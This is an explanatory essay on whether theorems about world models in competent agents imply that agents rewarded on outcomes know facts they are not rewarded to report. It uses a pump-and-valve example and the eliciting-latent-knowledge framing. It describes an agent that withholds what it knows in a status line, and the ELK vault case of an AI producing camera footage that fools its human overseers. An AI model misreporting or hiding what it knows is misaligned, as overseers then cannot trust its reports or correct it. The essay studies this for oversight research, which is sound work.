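# Do world-model theorems show that agents trained on outcomes know truths they are not rewarded to report?

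## What is being claimed when an agent is said to know more than it reports?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and sometimes receives a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it senses into actions, so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. No teacher supplies the correct action. For example, a backgammon program can learn how to play from wins and losses alone, with its designers specifying only what counts as winning.

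Several recent theorems show, roughly, that an agent that does well at many different tasks must encode a model of its environment. Some readers go further and infer that an AI system rewarded only for results must know facts it is not rewarded for stating, and that its overseers could extract those facts. That would help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, but the theorems bear directly on only some of the steps in this inference.

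### Outcomes, actions and reports

Outcome reward depends on what happens in the environment, or on a measurement of it, and not on whether the agent's statements are accurate. A report is a statement the agent makes about the environment, as distinct from the actions that earn its reward. For example, if a thermostat controlled the heating and also kept a written log of the room's temperature, the heating would be its action and the log would be its report. A reward for keeping the room warm would depend on the heating but not on the log.

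Language models show a looser version of the same split. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags, and did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The fit with the definition is imperfect because a final answer is also a statement, but here it serves as the action because it is what the reward measures. The written reasoning is closer to a report.

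Such reasoning can lose influence over the answer it accompanies. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 tasks, rewarding it for the final answer. They cut its reasoning short at successive points and checked whether the probability of its answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the reasoning mattered less to the answer after training than before. On the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, it mattered more. This pattern makes sense because reasoning comes before the answer and can help produce it, so rewarding answers can indirectly shape the reasoning. Rewarding outcomes does not have even this indirect effect on a report that doesn't influence the outcome.

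### The pump, the valve and the status line

Suppose an agent controls a water pump. Each day it chooses high or low pressure, and its reward is the amount of water delivered. Sensors on the pipe record vibrations, whose pattern depends on whether a certain valve is sound or cracked. For simplicity, assume the pattern is always enough to determine the valve's condition. The agent's overseers receive the same vibration traces but cannot interpret them.

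The agent also writes a status line each day, either "sound" or "cracked". Nobody scores this line or acts on it, so it is a pure report. If an engineer mended the valve whenever the line read "cracked", the line would affect the water supply and would be one more action.

A reporting rule specifies which of two possible lines the agent writes in each of the valve's two conditions. There are four such rules, excluding those that involve chance.

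| Reporting rule | Line when the valve is sound | Line when the valve is cracked | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sound" | sound | sound | $J$ |
| Always "cracked" | cracked | cracked | $J$ |
| The truth | sound | cracked | $J$ |
| The reverse of the truth | cracked | sound | $J$ |

The last column is the same all the way down, and a line of algebra shows why. Write $v$ for the condition of the valve, $P(v)$ for its probability, $\alpha(v)$ for the pressure the agent chooses in that condition, and $W(v, \alpha(v))$ for the water that results. The expected reward is

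$$J = \sum_v P(v)\, W(v, \alpha(v)).$$

The reward does not depend on the status line. An agent can run the pump as well as possible while following any of the four rules, or a random mixture of them, and earn the same amount. So the reward does not favor any rule over the others, and it does not encourage lying.

The rule the trained agent follows must then depend on something else: its network's initial weights, side effects of learning to run the pump, or earlier training. A controller built on a language model might lean towards true statements because of the text in its earlier training, not because of the water.

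Suppose the agent lowers the pressure on exactly the mornings when the valve is cracked, but the status line still reads "sound". We would naturally say that the agent knows about the crack and is withholding that information. Whether this description is right, and whether a good agent must fit it, depends on terms that have stricter meanings in the theorems than in conversation.

### Regret, world models and latent variables

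Regret measures an agent's lack of competence as the share of the best achievable success probability that it loses by acting as it does. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) writes it as $\delta = 1 - V/V^*$, where $V$ is the agent's probability of success at a task and $V^*$ is the highest probability that any policy could reach. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and the agent succeeds 72% of the time, its regret is 1 − 0.72/0.80, or 0.10. An agent can therefore have low regret at a task it is almost certain to fail, provided no policy could do much better. When success means delivering water, the accuracy of the status line affects neither regret nor reward.

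In ordinary speech, a world model is any inner picture of how things are, but the theorems use the phrase more narrowly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an approximation of the probabilities with which actions lead from one state of the environment to the next. For every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, the model contains an estimate of the true probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, accurate to within a stated error. For the pump, one of these probabilities would be the chance that a sound valve cracks by tomorrow if the agent runs the pump at high pressure today.

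A table of this kind lists what follows from each possible state. It has a row for a sound valve and a row for a cracked one, but it does not record which condition the valve is in this morning. Richens and colleagues point out that other researchers use "world model" for an internal representation of the present state. A reader who confuses the two uses will think the theorems cover more than they do.

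A latent variable is a fact that a given party cannot observe directly, so the same fact can be latent for one party and observable for another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Neptune. The planet was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. The earlier astronomers knew a fair amount about Neptune without having seen it, so a fact can be latent for someone who knows it.

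In another of their examples, a drone sends its human operators the raw output of a laser scanner, and the operators can see every data point but can't interpret the data. The shapes of nearby objects are latent for the humans and, strictly speaking, for the drone as well, since both observe only the scanner's readings. The drone's guesses about those shapes may still be far better. Similarly, the agent and its overseers both have the pump's vibration data, but the overseers can't infer from it that the valve is cracked. In discussions of oversight, "latent" usually means latent for the humans who ask the questions.

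### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave its name, usually shortened to ELK, to the oversight problem of training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about facts its overseers cannot check. A report is honest in this sense if it matches the system's own best guess, so an honest report can be false when the guess is wrong.

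Christiano and his co-authors imagine a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to humans. Some of the sequences that look good protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond. Christiano and his co-authors argue that the prediction model in some sense "knows" about the tampering, in quotation marks, because otherwise it could not have correctly predicted what the tampered camera would show. They relied on intuition to infer knowledge of a hidden fact from successful prediction, and the later theorems look like a way to make that inference rigorous.

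The vault also shows why it is hard to solve this problem by rewarding true reports. Overseers can reward correct answers only where they can tell which answers are correct. As Friedl and colleagues stress, feedback cannot depend directly on a variable that whoever gives it cannot observe. If the pump's overseers started scoring the status line, they would still have nothing to check it against. Christiano and colleagues note that even where humans can check a set of easy questions, an AI system that answers honestly and one that answers as a human would judge can give the same answers on that set and so receive the same score. Researchers have proposed ways around this, which are discussed later.

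### The argument in four premises

Applied to the pump, the inference from competence to recoverable knowledge runs as follows.

1. An agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must contain a world model.
2. The fact it does not report, that the valve is cracked, is part of that model.
3. An agent that contains the model thereby knows the fact.
4. What the agent knows, its overseers can recover.

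If all of this is true, the overseers can learn about the crack from an agent that nobody ever paid to mention it.

The theorems address Premise 1. Richens and colleagues prove a version of it for any agent whose regret stays below a limit across a sufficiently diverse set of goals, whatever the agent's design or training. The result therefore covers "model-free" agents, whose designers gave them no explicit model of the environment. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes a method for extracting such a model from an agent's estimates of future reward. Nayebi proves related results for agents that receive only signals of the environment's state (partial observability), as any machine with sensors ordinarily does.

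Premise 2 needs its own support, but popular versions of the argument tend to pass over it, perhaps because "a model of the environment" sounds as if it must include everything in the environment. Richens et al.'s proof covers environments that the agent observes fully, and they say it is unclear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about latent variables. Nayebi adds that no such theorem can force an agent to distinguish between states that its goals never test. Whether the model must include the crack therefore depends on what the agent has to be good at.

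Premise 3 depends on what "knows" means. A policy might determine a table of probabilities, in the sense that a mathematician could calculate the table from the agent's choices. Whether the agent knows what the table contains is a separate question. Richens and colleagues decline to make claims about what an agent knows. Friedl and colleagues use "knowledge" in its everyday sense and remark that philosophers have no generally accepted theory of knowledge.

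The theorems give some support to premise 4, the claim about recovery, because the proof by Richens and his co-authors is itself a procedure in which one gives the agent many goals, records its choices, and calculates the transition probabilities from them. They present this as a guarantee that one can extract an accurate world model from any sufficiently capable model-free agent, and they suggest it could help when an agent understands its environment better than its supervisor does. For premise 4 to hold, though, the pump's overseers must also be able to recover something more specific, the condition of one valve on one morning.

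How an overseer should spend time and money depends on which of these premises hold. If all four do, the agent already contains the information about the crack, and the overseer has to extract it by questioning the agent, examining its internal workings or training it to speak honestly. If only premise 4 fails, the agent has the knowledge but the overseer can't extract it, so the overseer should still work on better extraction tools.

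If premise 2 or 3 fails instead, there may be nothing to extract. An agent that runs the pump well without registering the crack cannot report it, however honest it is. The overseers would do better to buy an instrument that detects cracks, or to give the agent tasks that it cannot do well without detecting them. If the agent's behaviour varies with the crack but it has nothing that counts as a belief about it, overseers might still be able to use that behaviour as a gauge. They could not ask the agent for an honest report, though, because there would be no belief for the report to match.

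## What do the world-model theorems prove?

The first premise, that a broadly successful agent must contain a world model, goes back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things. Each theorem in this line uses some measure of success and shows that an agent that scores well enough on it must stand in some relation to its environment. In the oldest theorem, this relation is so weak that a pump with a jammed pressure lever can satisfy it, while the newer theorems yield a table of probabilities that an engineer could use for planning.

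### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning that it has the same structure. On their account, engineers designing such a regulator have to build in a model of the system.

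In their set-up, the system is in a state $S$, which varies at random. The regulator observes $S$ and responds with $R$. The state and the response together determine the outcome, $Z = \psi(R, S)$. In a heated house, $S$ might be the weather, $R$ the boiler's setting and $Z$ the indoor temperature.

A regulator counts as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by entropy,

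$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z),$$

which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. A regulator counts as simple if it uses no randomness that it could drop without changing the outcome.

Suppose the pump's valve is cracked on half of all days, and that pressure and valve combine like this:

| | Valve sound | Valve cracked |
|---|---|---|
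| High pressure | full flow | flood |
| Low pressure | half flow | half flow |

Suppose a controller uses low pressure on cracked days and tosses a coin to choose the pressure on sound days. It produces half flow three-quarters of the time and full flow one-quarter of the time, so the entropy of the flow is 0.81 bits. Because half flow is already more common, the controller can make the flow more predictable by using low pressure every day. The flow is then always half, and its entropy is zero.

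The general proof uses the same argument. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, having it always produce the one that is more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lowers its entropy. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy must therefore produce a single outcome in each state. It could still choose at random between two responses that lead to that outcome, but the simplicity requirement rules this out, so there is exactly one response per state, $R = f(S)$.

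The theorem therefore shows only that the simplest optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call that function a model, but a function can take the same value everywhere, as it does in the pump example. The winning controller keeps the pressure low whatever the condition of the valve, and a weight left on the lever would do the same. It delivers less water than a controller that raises the pressure on days when the valve is sound. But that second controller's output has one bit of entropy, because it alternates between full and half flow. Richens and colleagues object to the theorem on the same ground, and do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model of its environment.

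### A regulator that does not yet know its task

The regulator in the 1970 proof also receives the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) points out that a device that only copied its input to its output could qualify as a model, and he repairs the theorem in stages.

He first gives the regulator only some evidence $X$ about the state, such as the vibration trace, and replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility. The best response then depends on the evidence only through $P(S \mid X)$, the probability of each state given that evidence. Two traces that make a crack equally likely call for the same pressure. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it calculated these probabilities and then discarded the evidence. But a lookup table from traces to pressures could produce the same behaviour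 without calculating any probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later treatment of the problem, likewise concedes that the original theorem, Wentworth's early amendment and its own extension reveal nothing about internal structure.

To make the regulator store information internally, Wentworth gives it two inputs at different times. The regulator first receives the evidence $X$, stores some information $M$ about it, and loses the rest. A second input, $Y$, then specifies the task, and the regulator must choose its response from $M$ and $Y$ alone.

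Suppose the pump's controller reads a vibration trace at dawn, writes a memo, erases the trace and only then learns its task. The trace implies a 10% chance of a crack on one morning and a 60% chance on another. If the only possible task is to prevent floods, low pressure is best on both mornings, so the memo can be the same. But suppose the task could also be to deliver as much water as possible, with a day that ends in a flood counted as −1 day's supply. High pressure is then worth 0.8 of a day's supply on the first morning and −0.2 on the second, while low pressure is worth 0.5 on either. The best choice now differs between the mornings, so the memos must differ too, because the controller has nothing else to tell the mornings apart when it learns its task.

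Wentworth requires a set of tasks rich enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence imply different probabilities for the system's states, at least one task has different best responses. $M$ must therefore differ whenever $P(S \mid X)$ differs. He also requires the regulator to store no more than it needs, so $M$ differs only in those cases. The theorem doesn't determine how $M$ encodes these differences, since any code with one symbol for each distinct set of probabilities will do.

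This ties modelling to generality, because an agent that might face any of many tasks cannot turn its evidence straight into an action the way an agent with one fixed task can. Training a neural network loosely fits this pattern, since the weights store information from the training data before the network receives the inputs it has to handle. However, the theorem applies only to a perfect regulator that wastes no memory, and trained networks meet neither condition.

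Wentworth's model is also not a world model in the sense defined earlier, because it contains an estimate of the present state, such as the 60% chance that the valve is cracked this morning, but no transition probabilities.

### From new environments to new goals

Later theorems allow for imperfect agents and concern how the environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that cope with distributional shifts, which are changes in the environment such as a new water source or a clamp on a pipe. Richens and colleagues summarize the result as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model, which records what causes what as well as what tends to occur together. Suppose the crack makes the pipe vibrate. If someone clamps the pipe, the vibration stops but the crack remains. An agent that must keep working after that needs a model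 in which the crack causes the vibration, not the reverse.

The 2025 theorem concerns agents that face new goals in an unchanged environment, which requires strictly less knowledge than adapting to a changed one. A table of transition probabilities is enough to plan for any goal, and almost every such table is compatible with either direction of causation between two variables within the same time step. An agent could therefore perform perfectly on every goal in the theorem even if its policy doesn't determine whether cracks cause vibration or the reverse.

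The theorem also answers a challenge from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without internal representations. Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent built on that principle could be general without learning a model.

### What the 2025 theorem assumes

The environment in the proof has finitely many states. The agent always sees which state it is in and has at least two actions available. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other by some sequence of actions.

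That last condition is stricter than it seems. It excludes every case where an accident can permanently close off part of the environment, and overseers care a great deal about such accidents. The theorem covers the pump only if a cracked valve can be repaired, perhaps by calling an engineer.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. In this proof it never acts at random. Its goals come from a small formal language. A basic goal is a set of states, actions or both that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can require several basic goals in a fixed order, allow alternatives, or both. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps on a broken machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

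The depth of a goal, written $n$, is the number of basic goals in its longest chain. "Eventually run a sound valve at high pressure, and find it cracked at the next step" has depth 2.

Richens and colleagues define competence by regret, which must not exceed a limit $\delta$ for any goal of depth $n$ or less. They also call $\delta$ the failure rate. With $\delta = 0.2$, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often as the best possible policy. They make no assumption about how the agent reasons, or whether it reasons at all.

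Given all this, the policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals and as its regret falls. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster than this formula implies, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

### Reading a probability off the first action

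The proof gives a procedure for obtaining the estimate. Suppose an engineer wants to know $P$, the chance that a sound valve run at high pressure is cracked the next day. She gives the agent a goal made of 25 trials. In each trial, the agent must start with a sound valve, run it at high pressure and check whether it is cracked the next day. There is no time limit on having the valve mended between trials, so the agent can always complete all 25.

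The agent succeeds if its first action is high pressure and the 25 trials produce at most $k$ cracks, or if its first action is low pressure and they produce more than $k$. The agent cannot influence the number of cracks, which follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 25 tosses of a biased coin. Its best option is therefore to choose the first action that matches the likelier outcome. A goal like this is a diagnostic goal, built so that the agent's first choice is a bet on some fact about the environment. One might object that such goals already reward accuracy, and this objection matters again for Nayebi's theorems.

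The engineer notes the first action and stops there, because nobody has to run the trials. She then repeats the question with a different $k$. If the true value of $P$ is 0.3, these are the odds around the middle of the range:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ cracks | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.81 | low pressure |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.66 | low pressure |
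| 7 | 0.51 | 0.49 | high pressure |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | high pressure |

A perfect agent switches from low to high at $k = 7$. Dividing 7 by the 25 trials gives an estimate of 0.28, close to the true 0.3.

An imperfect agent may choose either bet when the two are almost equally good. With regret up to 0.2, it may choose either at $k = 7$, so its switch could come at 7 or 8 and the estimate could be 0.28 or 0.32. With regret up to 0.5, the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. The switch can't move far without lowering the agent's success by more than the limit allows.

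Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state fills in the whole table. For each entry, the regret limit has to hold only on the short series of bets about that entry, not on every goal of that depth. A policy that does well on these simple bets therefore contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in that environment.

### Rare events and short horizons

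Each of the 25 trials adds two steps to the chain and the opening action adds one, so the diagnostic goals above have depth 51. Putting $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0$ into the bound gives a maximum error of 0.10 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.01, the maximum error is about 0.02, which is smaller in absolute terms but twice the probability itself.

| True probability | Maximum error at depth 51 | As a multiple of the probability | Maximum error at depth 501 | As a multiple of the probability |
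|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.6 | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.006 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 6.3 | 0.002 | 2.0 |

Suppose a valve cracks on 1% of high-pressure days. The chance of no cracks in 25 trials is then 0.78, so a perfect agent bets on "at most $k$" cracks at every $k$, including zero. It would make the same bets if valves never cracked. Every probability below about 0.027 produces these same choices, so the engineer's estimate is zero for all of them. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with some regret or a limited horizon may never have to learn certain improbable transitions.

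Longer horizons would help, but they would have to be very long. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the true value, the bound requires a depth of about 200 when the probability is 0.5 and about 20,000 when it is 0.01. If cracks are rare, an agent can be very competent by the theorem's standard while its policy contains almost no information about how often they happen.

Long chains can compensate for high regret. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy has $\delta = 0.9$, but at depth 501 the maximum error for a probability of 0.5 is again 0.10. Long chains help because even a poor agent has to avoid bets that are nearly certain to lose.

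Myopic agents, at the other extreme, pursue only goals that the next state settles. The second theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that even a perfect myopic agent need not contain any world model. It only needs to know which action is most likely to lead directly to the states it wants, and a ranking of actions doesn't determine the probabilities. Suppose high and low pressure carry the same risk of a crack. Either choice is then optimal for an agent concerned only with the valve's state tomorrow, whether the risk is 1% or 99%, so the risk can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

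The theorem relies on pressure to learn, which comes from goals with several stages, where success depends on how often things happen as well as on which action is better. Training an agent with reward for the immediate result of each action does not by itself create that pressure.

### Why the recovered model is true of the environment

Economists and decision theorists have long inferred beliefs from choices. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if they were maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities. Those probabilities describe the chooser and may be very wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

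Their own theorem recovers the environment's actual probabilities because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds. An agent with badly mistaken expectations would lose too many of the bets. They also describe a variant for agents that are consistent but misinformed. This variant assumes only that the agent does well by the standard of its own model, and the same procedure then recovers that model, including its errors.

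Under the theorem, an agent can be sure of keeping its regret low over long chains of goals only if it has an accurate model of its environment. No agent can meet that standard where the environment's workings can't be learned accurately, so the theorem also limits what agents can achieve. The theorem alone cannot establish that a particular system contains an accurate model. Someone first has to show that the system meets the standard of competence on goals of the necessary depth, and a good record on its training tasks would not show that.

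### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They generated its transition probabilities at random, with at most five possible results for each action in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simplified version of the procedure that has weaker guarantees.

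At every level of experience and every goal depth, the agents failed completely on some goals. Their worst-case regret was therefore 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that level. The recovery still worked, with an average error of 0.171 for the least experienced agents on goals of depth 10 and 0.031 for the most experienced on goals of depth 200 or more. The error fell at about the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the depth of the goals that the agents could handle at low average regret. The theorem gives the same rate for worst-case regret. In this environment at least, low average regret was enough for the recovery to work.

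Querying agents with deeper goals did little to make up for their lack of experience. Agents with 500 steps of experience had tried each action in each state five times on average. Raising the goal depth from 10 to 600 lowered the average error for these agents only from 0.171 to 0.155.

However, these were model-based agents, which built explicit models from their experience and planned with them. The recovery procedure had no access to those models, so the experiment confirms that an observer can reconstruct a model from an agent's choices when the agent was designed to build one. It is not evidence that training on outcomes produces a model in an agent without such a component.

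### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the full state of its environment. Both assumptions fit real systems badly, and Cifuentes (2026) removes them in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that acts at random doesn't have a single switching point. It might choose high pressure with probability 0.4 at one value of $k$ and 0.7 at the next. Cifuentes looks for where the more probable first action changes, and proves that this point still reveals the transition probability if regret stays below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that knows nothing can keep its regret to at most 0.5 by tossing a fair coin. It wins half of these two-sided bets whatever the odds, and even the best agent can't do better than win them all.

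The price of randomness is a looser bound. For $m$ trials it is

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

With 25 trials, a probability of 0.5 and no regret, this comes to 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an agent that never randomizes. With regret up to 0.4, the two figures are 0.28 and 0.13. An agent that randomizes can stay within the same regret limit with a less accurate estimate of the probability.

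Cifuentes then proves that the same bound holds under partial observability. Taken at face value, the result covers even an environment in which every state looks the same, so the agent never has any idea where it is.

The result depends on how the goals are stated. They refer to the true states of the environment, not to the agent's observations, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The agent needs skill only for the opening bet, where it must judge the odds. It can satisfy the rest of the goal by acting at random, because the goals have no deadline and every state is reachable. Random behaviour will eventually run a sound valve at high pressure 25 times, and chance will determine the number of cracks.

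Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on these choices. If the goals referred only to observations and all states looked alike, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities, and nobody could recover them from it. It is an open problem which probabilities can be recovered in less extreme cases. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false, because acting at random would no longer be optimal.

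The theorem applies to the pump if training scores the agent by the valve's true condition. If the score came from instrument readings, the goals would be about observations and the theorem would not apply. Even where it does apply, it guarantees only the table of probabilities. An agent with no working sensors could satisfy it by betting as if valves crack on 30% of high-pressure days, without being able to tell whether today's valve is cracked. The extension to hidden states therefore brings premise 1 closer to real machines, but it does not support premise 2 for the fact the overseers want, which is whether today's valve is cracked.

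Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals on which the agent must succeed. In the original proof, a diagnostic goal with 25 trials lists every possible sequence of results, more than 33 million, as a separate way to win or lose the bet. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives per goal: either the transition happens several times in a row, or it fails to happen several times in a row. Richens and colleagues had used goals of this form in their experiment.

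For example, if $P$ is 0.3, the probability of a crack on the next trial is 0.30, while the probability of no cracks is 0.34 over three trials and 0.24 over four. A perfect agent therefore prefers a three-trial run without cracks to the single crack, but prefers the single crack to a four-trial run. From those two choices alone, the engineer can conclude that $P$ lies between 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, which for long horizons is faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original bound.

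### Models of part of an environment

A useful agent may not need a complete table. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that covers only an agent's affordances, the combinations of situation and action in which the action does roughly what the agent intends. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand beside the block, but not for a hand across the room, because that hand would close without touching the block.

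Their agent also need not succeed at every goal. It must come within a margin $\zeta$ of the best achievable success probability, and $\delta$ now stands for the chance that it misses this margin on a task drawn from a given distribution. For any afforded action, they show that

$$P\left(\text{error} \ge \phi + \epsilon\right) \le \frac{\rho^{\,n\epsilon}}{1-\rho}, \qquad \phi = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}, \qquad \rho = 2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

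Suppose an agent handles tasks of depth 100 and comes within 20 percentage points of the best success rate on 99% of them. The characteristic error $\phi$ is then 0.06, and the chance of an error above 0.11 is at most about 0.0004. If the agent comes that close on only 90% of the tasks, the upper limit on that chance rises to 0.19.

These figures assume that an agent's failures on different tasks are independent. This is unlikely to hold for a real agent, because one that has never learned how a particular valve behaves will probably fail at many of the tasks involving it. The very small probability in the first case is therefore best read as a property of the idealized agent.

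Khetarpal and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether a partial model reduces the computation needed for planning. They prompted a large language model to predict the results of actions in a simulated task of moving blocks on a table. With three blocks, a search limited to actions that the language model had proposed as possible reached a reward after 2.75 simulations on average, while an unrestricted search found none within the limit of four simulations. The averages come from four runs. Because the researchers instructed the language model to serve as a world model, the experiments don't test whether competent agents come to contain one.

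Because the theorem covers only affordances, it may leave out risks that the pump's overseers might want to know about. High pressure on a cracked valve causes a flood, which the agent never intends, so that combination is not one of its affordances. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy encodes how often such a flood would happen. A competent agent can lower the pressure whenever the valve is cracked, so it may not have needed to learn the risk of raising it.

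## Which facts must a competent agent track, and which can it ignore?

The argument's second premise is that the model a competent agent must contain includes the unreported fact. In the pump example, that fact is whether the valve is cracked this morning. An accurate table of transition probabilities does not record this, even under Cifuentes's extension to hidden states. The overseers need the agent to track the crack, meaning that it has an internal state that varies with the valve's condition, so that its behaviour can depend on that condition. Whether a competent agent must track the crack depends on how much ignoring it would reduce the agent's success.

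### The cost of ignoring the crack

Suppose the controller has a simpler choice than before. Each morning it either runs the pump, which sends water through the valve, or opens a pipe that bypasses the valve. The day is a success if the tank is full by evening. The valve is cracked on 20% of mornings, and the vibration trace still shows which ones.

| Action | Success if the valve is sound | Success if the valve is cracked | Success if chosen every day |
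|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pump | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Open the bypass | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An agent that uses the trace runs the pump on sound mornings and opens the bypass on cracked ones. It succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92. An agent that ignores the trace does best by opening the bypass every day, which succeeds with probability 0.80. Its regret is 1 − 0.80/0.92, or about 0.13, so any agent with regret below that must respond to the trace.

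It need not respond perfectly. Let $h$ be the share of cracked mornings on which the agent opens the bypass, and $f$ the share of sound mornings on which it does so unnecessarily. Its probability of success is then

$$V = 0.78 + 0.14h - 0.12f.$$

An agent with 5% regret has $V = 0.874$, so it must catch at least 67% of the cracks, even if it never opens the bypass unnecessarily. An agent with lower regret must catch more of them, and only an agent with zero regret must catch them all.

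The crack is decision-relevant, meaning that its presence changes which action is best for some goal on which the agent must succeed. The cause of the crack is not decision-relevant. Suppose frost causes some cracks and corrosion causes the rest. The bypass is the best choice in both cases, so an agent that treats all cracks alike still reaches 0.92. Even if the trace revealed the cause, the agent could ignore it without doing worse. An engineer who wants to know why the valves keep failing therefore can't assume that a good controller has learned the cause.

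Whether the agent must track the crack depends on how well the bypass works and how often cracks occur. If the bypass worked 96% of the time, it would be the best choice every morning and the agent could ignore the valve. If there were a crack on only 1% of mornings, an agent that always ran the pump would succeed with probability 0.942, while the best policy would reach 0.949. Its regret would be 0.7%, which few tests of competence would detect.

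Low regret never requires an agent to track a fact that its signals don't reveal, because regret compares the agent with the best policy available to an agent with the same signals. If the trace carried no information about the valve, for example, no policy could do better than 0.80, and an agent that always opened the bypass would have zero regret.

### What is worth observing before a decision?

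*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) studies these dependencies with causal influence diagrams. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before deciding. In the pump example, arrows run from the valve to both the trace and the water, from the trace to the agent's choice, and from the choice to the water.

An observation is material if deleting its arrow into the decision lowers the best achievable reward. Deleting the arrow from the trace lowers the best success rate from 0.92 to 0.80, so the trace is material. A variable that the agent does not yet observe has value of information if adding such an arrow would make it material.

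The diagram alone can sometimes show that a variable is not worth observing. If, given the agent's decision and all its other observations, the variable carries no further information about any reward the decision can affect, then observing it is worthless whatever the numbers are. Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based only on the arrows can rule out more variables than this one, because for every variable it leaves in, some choice of numbers makes that variable worth observing. Showing that an agent needs to track a fact therefore requires the numbers as well as the diagram.

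If the agent could see the valve directly, news of last night's frost would be useless to it, because frost affects the water only by cracking the valve. The same news would help an agent that had only an unreliable trace to go on, because frost makes a crack more likely. An agent with poor sensors can therefore benefit from facts that an agent with good sensors could ignore.

Everitt and colleagues also define a response incentive, which a variable has if every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, choose differently if someone changed that variable. They imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects the applicant's education and grades. Gender affects neither education nor grades, so the best predictor uses the school and doesn't need gender. Race has a response incentive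 even though the predictor never observes it, because changing an applicant's race could change their school and therefore the prediction.

The best pump controller responds to frost in the same indirect way. Frost cracks valves, which changes the trace and therefore the controller's choice, but the controller may still be unable to tell a crack caused by frost from one caused by corrosion. So even if an agent's behaviour varies with a fact, the agent may not distinguish that fact from others with the same effect.

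The status line does not affect the agent's reward, so no observation has any value for choosing what to write there under the value-of-information test.

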